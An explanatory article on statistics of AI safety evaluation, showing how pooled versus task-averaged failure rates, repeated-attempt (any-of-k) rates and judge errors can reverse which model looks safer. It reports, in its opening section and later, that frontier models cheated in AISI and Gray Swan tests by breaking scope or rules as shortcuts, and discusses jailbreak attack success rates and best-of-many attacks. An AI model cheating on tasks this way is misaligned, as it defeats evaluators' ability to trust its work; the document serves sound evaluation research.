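# How averaging failure rates can reverse which AI model looks safer

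## Failure rates and the two ways to average them

A safety test puts an AI model in situations where it could do something it should not, and applies a rule to decide whether it did. The failure rate is the number of failures divided by the number of attempts. Most tests now cover many kinds of situation, from a request for dangerous chemistry to a file-cleaning job where the model might delete the wrong thing. Each model therefore has many failure rates, and finding out which of two models is safer requires combining them. The two common ways of doing this can rank the models differently.

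One example is a test run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes the test, in which a model has to find a "flag", a string of letters and numbers somewhere in a simulated computer system. The model has to hack to find it, but only within a set scope. The failure AISI looks for is cheating, which means stepping outside the scope or breaking an explicit rule as a shortcut to the goal. A second AI model, the monitor, reads the full record of the tested model's reasoning and actions and marks whether it cheated at any point.

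A *failure* is whatever the tester counts against the model. An *item* is one test case, here a single exercise with its flag. A *run* is one attempt by the model at an item (AISI calls the record of a run a "trajectory"). A tester may run the same item many times, because models do not behave the same way every time. A *task* is a group of similar items that the tester reports together. For example, exercises in reverse-engineering software could make up one task, and exercises in exploiting security holes another. Other testers call this a category, scenario or suite, and AISI uses "task" for a single exercise, so it is worth checking what the word means in each source.

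AISI ran each model 475 times, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Every Frontier Model Cheated* (2026). The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that GPT-5.4, one of the five models, cheated in 14.1% of its runs, which is 67 runs. AISI treats its rates as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cases.

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by the AI security company Gray Swan, includes a measure of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary jobs. The published figure is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, adds that the scenarios span 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. So a scenario is a task, a variant is an item and each repeat is a run. Faisal also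 writes that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra gamed the system in 0.8% of scenarios, but this must be a share of runs, because 0.8% of 25 scenarios is a fifth of one scenario.

### The two formulas

Suppose a test has $K$ tasks. On task $k$ the model makes $n_k$ runs and fails $f_k$ of them, so its failure rate on that task is $r_k = f_k / n_k$.

The *pooled rate* ignores the boundaries between tasks. It is all the failures divided by all the runs:

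$$\text{pooled rate} = \frac{f_1 + f_2 + \dots + f_K}{n_1 + n_2 + \dots + n_K}$$

For the *task-averaged rate*, the tester works out each task's own rate first and then takes the plain mean:

$$\text{task-averaged rate} = \frac{r_1 + r_2 + \dots + r_K}{K}$$

These look like two different kinds of calculation, but they are the same kind. The number of failures in a task is its number of runs times its rate, $f_k = n_k r_k$. Put that into the pooled formula, write $N$ for the total number of runs, and it becomes

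$$\text{pooled rate} = \frac{n_1}{N} r_1 + \frac{n_2}{N} r_2 + \dots + \frac{n_K}{N} r_K$$

Both rates therefore have the form $w_1 r_1 + w_2 r_2 + \dots + w_K r_K$, where $w_k$ is the *weight* of task $k$, its share in the combined rate, and the weights add up to 1. The two formulas differ only in their weights. The pooled rate weights each task by its share of the runs, $n_k/N$, while the task-averaged rate gives every task the weight $1/K$.

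The pooled rate is also called the micro-average, and the task-averaged rate is called the macro-average. These terms come from research on search engines. The chapter *Evaluation* in van Rijsbergen's textbook *Information Retrieval* contrasts "micro-evaluation", which sums over all queries before dividing, with "macro-evaluation", which averages over queries. Lewis's *Evaluating Text Categorization* describes the same two methods for programs that sort documents into categories, calling them microaveraging and macroaveraging, and machine learning still uses those terms.

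The textbook section *Evaluation of text classification* gives an example of a program that assigns documents to two classes. The program is right on 10 of its 20 assignments to one class (50%) and 90 of its 100 assignments to the other (90%). The mean of the two rates is 70%. Pooling all the assignments gives 100 right out of 120, or 83%, which is much closer to 90% because the larger class supplies five-sixths of the assignments.

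Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Simpson's Bias in NLP Training*, give two conditions under which a ratio of sums must equal a mean of ratios. Either all the denominators are equal, or all the ratios are. In a safety test, the two averages must therefore agree if every task has the same number of runs, or if the model fails at the same rate on every task. Otherwise they can agree only by accident.

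### Models A and B

A tester runs two invented models, A and B, once each on the same 1,000 items: 800 chat requests, 150 coding assignments and 50 jobs in a web browser. For simplicity, we treat the rates as exact and ignore chance.

| Task | Items | Model A failures | Model B failures | Weight in pooled rate | Weight in task-averaged rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 800 | 8 (1%) | 32 (4%) | 80% | 33.3% |
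| Coding | 150 | 15 (10%) | 9 (6%) | 15% | 33.3% |
| Browser | 50 | 10 (20%) | 4 (8%) | 5% | 33.3% |
| **Pooled rate** | 1,000 | 33 (**3.3%**) | 45 (**4.5%**) | | |
| **Task-averaged rate** | | **10.3%** | **6.0%** | | |

A looks safer on the pooled rate, at 3.3% against B's 4.5%. The task-averaged rate reverses the order and widens the gap, with A at 10.3% and B at 6.0%.

Both averages use the same six task rates but weight them differently. For model A, the pooled rate is 0.80 × 1% + 0.15 × 10% + 0.05 × 20%, which is 0.8 + 1.5 + 1.0 = 3.3%. For model B, it is 3.2 + 0.9 + 0.4 = 4.5%. With weights of one third, A's rate is (1 + 10 + 20) / 3 = 10.3% and B's is (4 + 6 + 8) / 3 = 6.0%.

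This is a *reversal*: one way of combining the results makes model A look safer, and another makes model B look safer. (It is a relative of Simpson's paradox, the better-known case of a comparison that turns round when someone merges groups.)

Both averages are correct, but they measure different quantities, which statisticians call estimands. If you draw one run at random from all 1,000 of a model's runs, the chance that it is a failure is 3.3% for A and 4.5% for B. If you instead pick one of the three tasks at random, each with the same chance, and then draw a run from that task, the chance of a failure is 10.3% for A and 6.0% for B.

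Both sets of weights depend on how the tester built the test, not on the models. The pooled weights depend on how many items the tester wrote for each task. If the tester had written 150 browser items instead of 50, with the same failure rates, each model would have failed 53 of 1,100 items, and the pooled rates would have been equal. With still more browser items, B would have had the lower pooled rate. The task-averaged weights depend on how the tester divided the items into tasks. If the chat items had been split into eight topics of 100 each, again with the same failure rates, the test would have had ten tasks. The task-averaged rate would then have been 3.8% for A and 4.6% for B, so A would again have looked safer. Equal weights are therefore neutral only relative to the list of tasks the tester chose.

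A single combined figure can also describe one model poorly, even when it isn't being compared with another. A's pooled failure rate is 3.3%, but it fails one browser job in five. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026), a guide for applied researchers, has a similar example with 100 observations in three classes. The program classifies 80 correctly, so its pooled recall (the share of cases it gets right) is 80.0%. The mean of the three classes' recalls is 74.4%, because the program finds only half the cases in one class. A task average can be misleading too. A's task-averaged failure rate is 10.3%, although it gets 99% of chat requests right.

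The choice of average can change a published comparison considerably without reversing it. *Evaluation of text classification* reprints results for several methods of sorting newswire articles into 90 topics, scored by F1, a measure that combines precision (the share of a program's assignments that are right) with recall. Support vector machines lead the nearest-neighbour method by 89 to 86 on the micro-average, but both score 60 on the macro-average.

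The label "macro" does not always specify how a number was calculated. In *Macro F1 and Macro F1*, Opitz and Burst (2019) found two formulas in use under the name "macro F1". One averages the F1 scores of the classes. The other averages precision and recall over the classes, then computes F1 from the two means. The results can differ by as much as 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, and they can rank programs differently. Failure rates are simpler than F1 and leave less room for this ambiguity, but a "macro-averaged failure rate" could still be a mean over scenarios, hazard categories or source datasets, and each choice uses different weights.

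### When a decision rests on one number

None of this would matter much if everyone read the whole table. Often they read one line of it.

Developers have tied the release of a model to single rates. The LessWrong post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* quotes two thresholds from the risk framework of xAI (2025), the company behind the Grok models. To be acceptable for deployment, a model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries and have a dishonesty rate below 1 in 2 on MASK, a test of whether models lie. If the 1-in-20 limit applied to models A and B, the result would depend on which average was used. Both models would pass on the pooled rate, which is under 5% for each, but fail on the task-averaged rate, which is over 5% for each. The company's later framework, xAI (2026), still requires evaluations before public release, but the final decision also reflects "an overall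 judgment based on all the available evidence", which could include results for a single task, such as the browser row.

Buyers are in a similar position. MLCommons, an industry consortium, runs a safety benchmark for chat systems with 12,000 private test prompts in twelve hazard categories. MLCommons' *A collaborative, transparent approach to safer AI* presents the results as something organisations can use directly in their decisions. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* explains that a system gets an overall grade and a grade for each hazard, from Poor to Excellent, based on the percentage of its responses that break the standard. A buyer who looks only at an overall figure can choose the worse model for the job. Someone who wants a browser agent and goes by the pooled rate will choose model A, which fails browser jobs two and a half times as often as B. If they want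 a chat assistant and use the task-averaged rate instead, they will choose B, which fails four times as often as A on chat.

Rankings make the problem worse because they need one number per model, and readers may never learn how the results were combined. In *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, Opitz (2024) surveyed recent research competitions and found that organisers often gave no convincing argument for their choice of measure, which can make a ranking seem arbitrary. *Gate AI* (2026), a security benchmark for language models that draws on many datasets, does better by reporting both averages, on the grounds that the larger datasets dominate the micro average.

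Gray Swan's tracker shows both kinds of average on one page and labels them. The cheating figures are task-averaged. A pooled figure comes from the Arena, the company's public competitions in breaking models' safeguards, which recorded 157,308 breaks in 5.7 million attempts, or 2.8%. It covers 26 of the 147 models the Arena has tested. How much the choice of average could matter depends on the gap between the models. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%, so only a very uneven set of weights could reverse their order, if any could. The order of GPT-6.2 Astra and its sibling GPT-6.2 Sol, which cheated in 1.1%, could change more easily, because a difference of 7.5 percentage points in one of the 25 scenarios is enough to produce the 0.3-point gap between their averages.

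## Choosing the average that matches the safety claim

Model A has the lower pooled failure rate, and model B has the lower task-averaged rate. Further arithmetic on the same table can't show which is safer, because "safer" could mean that a model fails less often for the people who use it or that it has no weak spot for an attacker to find. A could be safer in one sense and B in the other, so an evaluator has to decide what to claim before choosing an average to support it.

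### What a failure rate estimates

An *estimand* is the exact quantity that a computed rate is meant to estimate. For example, Model A's pooled rate of 3.3% could estimate the share of all requests to A next month that will end in a failure. Whether that estimate is good depends on what people will ask A to do next month, which the test results don't show.

*Improving the Validity and Practical Usefulness of AI/ML Evaluations* (Binette and Reiter, 2024) adapts to AI the international clinical trial guidelines for defining an estimand. Under this scheme, an evaluator states the scope of the claim (which situations it covers), how they obtain and handle the test data, the metric, and the method of aggregation. Choosing between two averages changes the scope as well as the aggregation, because a set of weights describes a population of requests.

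In one of their examples, a benchmark of formatting instructions, Llama 2 7B succeeded on 88% of the easy questions and 36% of the hard ones, while Mistral 7B succeeded on 80% and 45%. In an even mix of easy and hard questions, Mistral leads by 62.5% to 62%. Llama leads once easy questions make up more than 53% of the mix. Which model is "better at following formats" can therefore depend on whether the share of easy questions is 50% or 55%, which few readers of such a claim would guess.

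An ordering under one estimand is therefore not evidence of the same ordering under another. In *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?*, Huang (2026) applied this rule to public rankings of AI agents. One of them, SWE-bench Verified, has 500 programming problems from 12 code repositories. An agent built on Claude 4.5 Opus solved 79.2% of the problems, ahead of one built on Doubao-Seed-Code at 78.8%. When Huang gave every repository the same weight, the Doubao agent led by 78.0% to 76.8%. Most such changes are within the range of chance, however. Of the 45 pairs among the ten agents with the highest raw scores, 39 had a reweighted gap that was either under 2 points or too uncertain to call.

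### When two rates are comparable

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) sets two conditions for comparing attack success rates. An attack success rate is a failure rate that measures the share of attempts to make a model misbehave that a human or AI judge marks as successful. Developers and researchers use these rates to claim that one system is safer than another. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that such a claim compares two estimands, the underlying quantities that the rates are used to estimate.

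Their first condition, which they call conceptual coherence, is that the estimands must be comparable. They imagine a medical study that compares three-year survival under the standard treatment with two-year survival under a new one. The new treatment would look better even if it did nothing, and enrolling more patients would not fix this. The same problem is easy to miss in AI testing. For example, one rate may count an attack as successful if any of several hundred attempts works, while the other allows only one attempt.

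Task weights are part of this condition. Chouldechova and colleagues include a "goal distribution" in the estimand, meaning how often each kind of harmful request comes up, and any set of task weights implies one. If one report gave A's pooled rate of 3.3% and another gave B's task-averaged rate of 6.0%, a reader could not compare them, because the two rates are based on different mixes of requests. Two pooled rates can't be compared either if each developer pooled over its own set of items.

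The second condition is measurement validity: the rates must be accurate measurements of the estimands. The judge is one source of error. If $\alpha$ is the true failure rate, TPR is the share of real failures that the judge catches and FPR is the share of safe responses that it wrongly flags, then on average

$$\text{measured rate} = \text{TPR} \times \alpha + \text{FPR} \times (1 - \alpha)$$

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two systems that each have a true failure rate of 50% and a judge that is 80% accurate on both. The measured failure rates are 46% for the first system and 60% for the second. This happens if the judge catches 76% of the first system's failures and flags 16% of its safe responses, but catches 90% of the second system's failures and flags 30% of its safe responses.

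By the same formula, a judge with the same error rates on every task can still distort some tasks' failure rates more than others. If a judge catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 1% of safe responses, A's measured chat failure rate would be 1.9%, nearly double the true 1%, and its measured browser rate would be 18.8% instead of 20%. Choosing better weights does not correct these errors.

The items can be invalid too. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 supposedly harmful prompts from an earlier study, ten for each of 16 kinds of policy violation. One of the adult content prompts asked for tips on using adult dating apps. They judged that complying with one of the ten prompts on political activities would clearly break OpenAI's policy, and they considered seven borderline and two clearly harmless. A task-averaged rate would still give the political activities category a sixteenth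 of the total weight.

### Four claims and the rates that fit them

**Expected failures in ordinary use.** If a company claims that its assistant will fail on fewer than 4% of customers' requests, the average should weight each task by its share of real use, known as the *deployment mix*. A pooled rate does this only if the test's items follow the same mix. If A and B's users make 80% chat requests, 15% coding requests and 5% browser requests, then A is the better choice and will produce about 12 fewer failures per thousand requests. But if the tester wrote 800 chat items because they are easy to write, the company can infer very little from the pooled rate about how often its customers' requests will fail. Reweighting is simple once someone knows the mix, but the items within each task also have to resemble what users ask for, and no choice of task weights can ensure that.

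**Breadth of protection across kinds of harm.** Equal task weights fit the claim that a model resists harmful requests of all kinds. Frequency weights don't, because they would give almost no weight to requests for help with a nerve agent just because those requests are rare. With equal task weights, B is ahead. Gray Swan's cheating rate, an equal average over 25 scenarios, supports this kind of claim, but it doesn't estimate how often a customer's agent will cheat.

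*SORRY-Bench* (2024), a test of whether models refuse unsafe requests, weights its categories equally. Its developers sorted the prompts of ten earlier datasets into 44 categories and found the coverage very uneven, with too many prompts on hacking and fraud, for instance, and too few on self-harm. They then assembled ten prompts for every category, writing new ones where the old datasets had too few. The average over prompts therefore equals the average over categories.

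**No task above a set limit.** A model could refuse everything in 43 of those 44 categories, comply with everything in the last one, and have an average failure rate of only 2.3%. To rule this out, an evaluator needs the highest task rate, which is 20% for A and 8% for B. If the limit is 10% for every task, only B passes.

No average can do this job. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), a guide to building indexes that rank countries, explains why: in a weighted average, a good result in one area makes up for a bad result in another. If the analyst does not accept that trade, the handbook recommends a method that rules it out. The worst task is also the right thing to look at when an attacker can choose the task, since someone who wants to misuse A will send it browser jobs. (A persistent attacker can also try many times, which calls for an any-of-k rate, the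 share of items on which at least one of k runs fails.)

**Expected harm.** Failures are not equally bad. A rude chat reply costs less than a deleted customer database. If $u_k$ is the share of use that falls to task $k$, $r_k$ the failure rate there and $s_k$ the average severity of a failure, the expected harm per request is

$$u_1 r_1 s_1 + u_2 r_2 s_2 + \dots + u_K r_K s_K$$

Suppose that deployment has the same 80/15/5 mix as the test, and that a chat failure does 1 unit of harm, a coding failure 5 and a browser failure 20. Over 1,000 requests, A fails 33 times and B fails 45 times, but A's failures do more harm in total. They add up to 8 × 1 + 15 × 5 + 10 × 20 = 283 units, compared with 32 × 1 + 9 × 5 + 4 × 20 = 157 for B.

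Those severities are invented, and real ones are often little better than guesses, so it can help to work out the break-even point instead. If chat and coding failures are equally bad, B does less harm as long as a browser failure is more than three times as bad as either. People who can't agree on the exact ratio may well agree that it is above three. The formula also assumes that a browser failure by A is as serious, on average, as one by B. If A's browser failures are mostly clicks on the wrong tab and B's are mostly unauthorised payments, each model needs its own severities.

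### The same choice in medical trials

Medical researchers have worked on a very similar problem in cluster-randomised trials, which assign treatments to whole groups, such as hospitals or villages, instead of to individual patients. *Estimands in cluster-randomized trials* (Kahan, Li and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes the participant-average effect, which weights every patient equally, from the cluster-average effect, which weights every cluster equally.

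They illustrate the difference with a fictional trial. Three small clusters have 10 participants each and a treatment effect of 5. Three large clusters have 100 participants each and an effect of 1. The average effect is 1.4 over all 330 participants and 3 over the six clusters.

The averages differ because outcomes, or the effect of the treatment, vary with the size of the cluster. Statisticians call this *informative cluster size*. Large hospitals may have more experienced staff, for example. When researchers measure the effect as a difference in means or in risks, the two averages differ only if the treatment itself works better or worse in large clusters. Having healthier patients in large clusters does not change this.

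In a safety test, the tasks are the clusters, and the gap between two models' failure rates corresponds to the treatment effect. Compared with B, A fails 3 percentage points less often on chat (800 items), 4 points more often on coding (150 items) and 12 points more often on browser jobs (50 items). So A does worse relative to B on the tasks with fewer items. If A had been 3 points better on all three tasks, both averages would have shown it 3 points better, however hard the browser jobs were.

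Kahan and colleagues choose between the participant average and the cluster average according to the trial's purpose. For a hospital programme to reduce deaths, they favour the participant average because it gives the effect on the population. For a trial to stop doctors prescribing unnecessary antibiotics, the cluster average may also be of interest because it describes the effect on doctors' habits. A claim about harm to users resembles the hospital programme, while a claim about how a model tends to behave across many kinds of situation is closer to the antibiotics trial.

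The analogy is weaker in one respect, because the number of patients in a hospital's cluster usually depends partly on how many sick people go there, while the number of items in a task depends on what the tester chose to write. The participant average is therefore most similar to the use-weighted rate, and it is similar to the pooled rate only when the test has the same mix of tasks as deployment.

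In *Demystifying estimands in cluster-randomised trials*, Kahan, Blette and colleagues (2024) show that the choice of average can change a trial's conclusion. They reanalysed RESTORE, a trial of a sedation protocol for children on ventilators, with 2,449 children in 31 clusters of 12 to 272. The outcome was a side effect, noisy breathing after doctors removed the breathing tube. They measured the effect as an odds ratio, where a value above 1 means that the protocol raised the odds. The odds ratio was 1.65 (95% confidence interval 1.02 to 2.67) when every child had equal weight and 1.38 (0.87 to 2.19) when every cluster had equal weight. By the usual standard, the increase is statistically significant in the first analysis but not in the second.

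The odds ratio was 2.26 in the seven largest clusters and 1.15 in the other 24, which looks like informative cluster size. But the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.21). *Informative cluster size in cluster-randomised trials* (Kahan, Li and colleagues, 2023) reports similarly suggestive evidence from a reanalysis of a trial comparing blood transfusion rules in six hospitals, where the two averages were more than 10% apart for 5 of 17 outcomes. In a simulation, five or more such gaps occurred by chance 4.8% of the time, but two of the five outcomes had 46% of their data missing.

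### Objections to each average

The main objection to pooling is that whoever wrote the benchmark sets the weights, perhaps without realizing it, through the number of items of each type. Tripling the number of browser items was enough to eliminate A's lead. The ten datasets behind SORRY-Bench suggest that real item counts can be just as arbitrary.

This is a good argument against using item counts as weights without checking them, but it doesn't favor equal weights in particular. An evaluator who knows the deployment mix can weight the tasks by it instead. Pooling has an advantage when the items are a random sample of actual requests, because the pooled rate is then a sound estimate of the failure rate in use, and nobody has to divide the requests into tasks.

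Equal weighting makes A's average noisier. One more browser failure would raise A's task-averaged rate by 0.67 points, 16 times as much as the 0.04 points from one more chat failure. If we treat the rates as estimates rather than exact values, the standard error of A's task-averaged rate is about 2.1 points, compared with 0.5 for its pooled rate. The browser task has 5% of the items but contributes 84% of the variance of the task-averaged rate.

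The remedy is to collect more data on the small tasks. Spreading the same 1,000 items evenly over the three tasks would reduce the standard error to about 0.9 points. Giving the noisy tasks less weight instead would change the quantity being estimated. The OECD handbook warns that weighting by the quality of the data can favour whatever is easy to measure.

The more serious problem is that equal weights depend on how the tester divides the tasks. Splitting chat into eight topics, with unchanged failure rates, put A ahead, and a smaller split can do the same. With five topics there are seven tasks, and A's task-averaged rate is (5 × 1 + 10 + 20) / 7 = 5.0%. With six topics the order reverses:

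| Chat counted as | Tasks in all | A, task-averaged | B, task-averaged | A, pooled | B, pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 task | 3 | 10.3% | **6.0%** | **3.3%** | 4.5% |
| 5 tasks | 7 | 5.0% | **4.9%** | **3.3%** | 4.5% |
| 6 tasks | 8 | **4.5%** | 4.75% | **3.3%** | 4.5% |

Neither model has changed its behaviour on any item. The pooled rates stay the same because the split adds no runs or failures.

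Categories in real benchmarks can overlap. *GMP* (2026), a content moderation benchmark, analyzes the overlap among SORRY-Bench's 44 categories. The most similar pair is "System Intrusion" and "Malware Code Generation", which often describe steps of the same attack. A model that is bad at refusing hacking requests may therefore have that weakness counted twice, and a tester would have a good reason to merge the two categories.

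*Balance of Benchmarks* (2026) reports an experiment in which listing a benchmark four extra times under equal weights moved models by about two places in the ranking on average, and by 73 in the worst case. When the ranking method treated the known copies as one benchmark throughout, no model moved.

Exact copies are easy to handle. For tasks that are only similar, *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces* (Berriaud and Wattenhofer, 2025) proposes a weighting in which near-duplicates share weight. The designer first picks a measure of how different any two tasks are. A formula then sets the weights so that every task gets some weight, similar tasks get similar weights, and adding a near-copy of one task barely changes the weights of tasks very different from it. Six nearly identical chat topics would then share roughly the weight of one task, and B would keep its lead.

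This still requires judgement, because the designer has to choose the measure of difference. If the six chat topics were fraud, self-harm, bomb-making and three other distinct harms, a claim about breadth of protection should count them as six, and A's lead would be deserved. Statistics alone can't settle whether two items measure the same thing. In the OECD handbook's example, two indicators of e-business, the share of firms that use the internet and the share that have a website, had a correlation of 0.88, yet whether they measured the same thing was still open to argument. The best an evaluator can do is justify the list of tasks on grounds unrelated to the models' results, and check whether reasonably merging or splitting tasks would change the models' ranking.

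The worst-task rate depends on the same decisions. Splitting a task can never lower the highest rate and will often raise it. Chance also pushes it up. If a model has a true failure rate of 5% on each of ten tasks with 20 items each, there is a 54% chance that at least one task will show a rate of 15% or more. Chance can also make the rate on a small task look too low. B's 4 failures in 50 browser jobs are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 3% to 19%, so its true rate could well be above the 10% limit. To claim that the failure rate on a task is below a limit, an evaluator should show that the upper end of the confidence interval is below it. For a limit of 1%, that takes about 300 runs without a failure.

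### Fixing the choice in advance

| Claim | Fitting average | Data needed | Safer model in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model will fail less often in ordinary use | Task rates weighted by the deployment mix; the pooled rate only if the items follow that mix | Shares of real use by task; items that resemble real requests | A, if use is 80% chat, 15% coding and 5% browser |
| The model protects broadly across kinds of harm | Task-averaged rate | A list of distinct harms, with reasons for it; enough items in each | B, if chat is one task |
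| No task is above a set limit | None; use the highest task rate | The limit; enough runs on every task to put an upper bound on its rate | B on the observed rates, though 50 browser items are too few to be sure |
| The model will do less harm | Use × failure rate × severity, added up over tasks | Shares of real use; the average severity of a failure in each task | B, with the severities given above |

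Every row also needs results for both models on every task with nonzero weight. Huang had this problem with a benchmark of four web agents, one of which had no runs on one group of tasks. The comparison of all four had to leave that group out, so it supported a narrower claim.

The evaluator should choose the row, the list of tasks and the weights before seeing any results. Once the results are known, A's developer can make a reasonable case for pooling and B's developer can make one for equal weights, without either saying anything false. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US standards agency NIST, describes draft guidance that starts with defining an evaluation's objectives, then moves on to running it and analysing the results.

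*Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (2026), for example, compares 15 language models on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, using three sets of weights fixed in advance: equal weight for every subject, weight by number of questions, and double weight for 23 scientific and quantitative subjects. The ranking stayed the same under all three, although the scores changed, and the leading model was always about 10 percentage points ahead of the second. Fixing the weights in advance removed any suspicion that they had been chosen to produce that result.

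Sometimes the evaluator finds a real mistake in the plan after the results come in, such as two tasks that contain the same items. The evaluator can correct it, as long as the report gives the failure rates under both the original and corrected plans.

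## Choosing the unit to count: run, item, step or claim

A task's failure rate may be the share of runs, items, agent steps or statements in an answer that fail. Changing which of these is counted can reverse a comparison between models, just as changing the task weights can. In the three-task example, the tester ran every item once, so the share of failed runs equaled the share of failed items. The two can differ when a tester runs items more than once.

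### Repeated runs

Suppose the tester gives models A and B a new task of 100 items, each a harmful request, and runs each item many times. A has a 2% chance of failing each item on any run. B has a 50% chance of failing each of ten items on any run and never fails the other 90. A's failure rate per run is 2% and B's is 0.10 × 50% = 5%, so A looks safer.

The tester could also ask on how many items the model fails at least once in $k$ runs. The share of such items is the *any-of-k rate*. If a model fails an item with probability $p$ on each run, independently of the other runs, then it gets through $k$ runs without a failure with probability $(1-p)^k$. The chance of at least one failure is therefore $1-(1-p)^k$, and averaging this over $n$ items gives

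$$\text{any-of-}k\text{ rate} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[1-(1-p_i)^k\right]$$

For A this is $1 - 0.98^k$. For B only ten items contribute, so it is $0.10 \times (1 - 0.5^k)$.

| Runs per item ($k$) | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | **2.0%** | 5.0% |
| 5 | **9.61%** | 9.69% |
| 6 | 11.4% | **9.8%** |
| 15 | 26.1% | **10.0%** |
| 100 | 86.7% | **10.0%** |

The order reverses between five and six runs. B's rate cannot exceed 10%, because 90 of its items never fail, while A's keeps rising towards 100%.

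The per-run rate depends only on the mean of the items' failure probabilities, but the any-of-k rate also depends on how they vary across items. For a given mean, the any-of-k rate is highest when all items are equally likely to fail, as they are for A. A model that always failed two of the 100 items and never failed the rest would have the same 2% per-run rate as A, but its any-of-100 rate would be only 2%.

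If people send each request once, A is better because it fails 20 times per thousand requests and B fails 50 times. An attacker who wants an answer to one particular request and can try 100 times has an 87% chance of getting it from A, but will get it from B only if the request is one of the ten on which B is weak. If the attacker would accept any of the 100 answers and knows where B is weak, they need two tries on average with B and 50 with A. "Safer against attackers" is therefore too vague to determine which unit to count, because it doesn't specify whether the attacker needs one particular answer or any of them.

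Repeating items also doesn't replace writing more of them. If the tester runs each item 100 times, B has 10,000 runs, and treating them all as independent gives its 5% rate a standard error of about 0.2 percentage points. But if the 100 items are a random sample of similar requests, the main uncertainty is how many weak ones the sample happened to include. The standard error is then about 1.5 points, and more runs of the same items will hardly reduce it. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) includes a similar warning about some of its confidence intervals. They reflect the variation between attempts at the same problem but not all of the variation between problems, so they can be too narrow when there are few problems.

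### Best-of-many figures in published comparisons

An attack success rate is usually a share of requests rather than attempts, as Chouldechova and colleagues point out, and researchers differ in how many attempts they allow per request. One 2023 paper compared two attack methods on Llama 2 13B, a chat model from Meta, and reported success rates of 0.89 and 0.31. For the first, the researchers generated 392 responses to each request, and a scoring model picked the one to be judged. For the second, they generated only one response to each request. An attack with a 1% chance of succeeding on each response has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392, so the two rates can't show which method works better.

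Chouldechova and colleagues then ran their own test with 100 requests and two Llama 2 models. They drew 49 responses to each request under each of 49 settings that varied how random the responses were. The single-run rate stayed near 0.2 except at the most random settings. The best-of-49 rate rose as the responses became more random.

They explain this by how failure probabilities varied across items. With more randomness, many requests became less likely to produce a failure, while others went from almost no chance of failure to a small one, and the mean hardly changed. But when an item's failure rate rises from 0% to 2%, its chance of failing at least once in 49 runs rises by 63 points. When the rate falls from 60% to 50%, that chance barely changes, because the item is still almost certain to fail at least once.

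The same mismatch can make a baseline look too low. Another study sampled about 50 responses per request for each of 17 attack methods, but only one for each plain request. On Llama 2 7B, the plain requests had a success rate of 0.31. When Chouldechova and colleagues allowed them 50 responses too, the rate was 0.83. The best of the 17 methods had reached 0.88, and most were below 0.6. Chouldechova and colleagues used their own judge, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that much of the apparent effectiveness of some methods came from repetition.

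Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tested two attack methods on 50 requests to a model called Vicuna and found that the ranking reversed when they changed the number of attempts allowed. The first method led by 32 percentage points when it could draw up to 25 responses per request and the second drew one. When each could draw at most five, the first method trailed by 50 points. This change also cut the first method's separate searches from five to one, so the number of responses may not explain the whole difference. They add that equal numbers of responses can still hide unequal effort, because some methods use far more computation per response.

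### Judge errors add up too

With a large $k$, a judge has many chances to raise a false alarm, and one is enough to mark an item as failed. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 1% of safe responses, independently each time. An item that never fails then has a 63% chance of at least one false alarm in 100 runs. B's measured any-of-100 rate would be about 67%, although its true rate is 10%. The same judge would raise B's measured per-run rate by only about one point.

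Nguyen and colleagues' repeated runs show how much the choice of judge can affect the failure count. They sent 50 unaltered harmful requests to Llama 2 7B, 100 times each. A judge that only checked for refusal phrases marked all 50 requests as failures. A language model that also scored how specific and convincing each response was marked 25. Both judges had marked none of the 50 in the main benchmark, so the repeats probably exposed some real failures, but the exact share is uncertain. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) makes a similar point about a test that allows attackers many attempts. The model and the grader both have to perform reliably on every attempt, so OpenAI expects the results to vary more as the number of attempts grows.

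An evaluator who reports an any-of-k rate should have people check the flagged responses, at least for items that failed only once or twice.

### Estimating the rate for more runs than the test had

When a tester has run an item $n$ times and seen $c$ failures, the obvious estimate of its any-of-k rate is $1-(1-c/n)^k$. This tends to come out too low. A better estimate, for $k$ no larger than $n$, is the share of all possible sets of $k$ runs that contain a failure:

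$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

With two failures in ten runs and $k = 5$, it gives 78%, where the obvious formula gives 67%.

When $k$ is larger than $n$, the tester has to assume something about the items that have not failed yet. An item with a true failure probability of 0.5% has a 61% chance of showing no failures in 100 runs. If it shows none, the obvious formula gives it a failure rate of zero for any number of runs, even though it has a 99% chance of failing at least once in 1,000.

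Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, deal with this by assuming that the items' failure probabilities follow a Beta distribution. This is a family of curves on the range from 0 to 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Its density at $p$ is proportional to $p^{\alpha-1}(1-p)^{\beta-1}$. Multiplying by $(1-p)^N$, the chance of no failure in $N$ runs, and adding up over all $p$ gives the share of items that have not failed after $N$ runs. The any-of-N rate is 1 minus that share:

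$$1-\frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)\,\Gamma(\beta+N)}{\Gamma(\beta)\,\Gamma(\alpha+\beta+N)} \;\approx\; 1-\frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\,N^{-\alpha}$$

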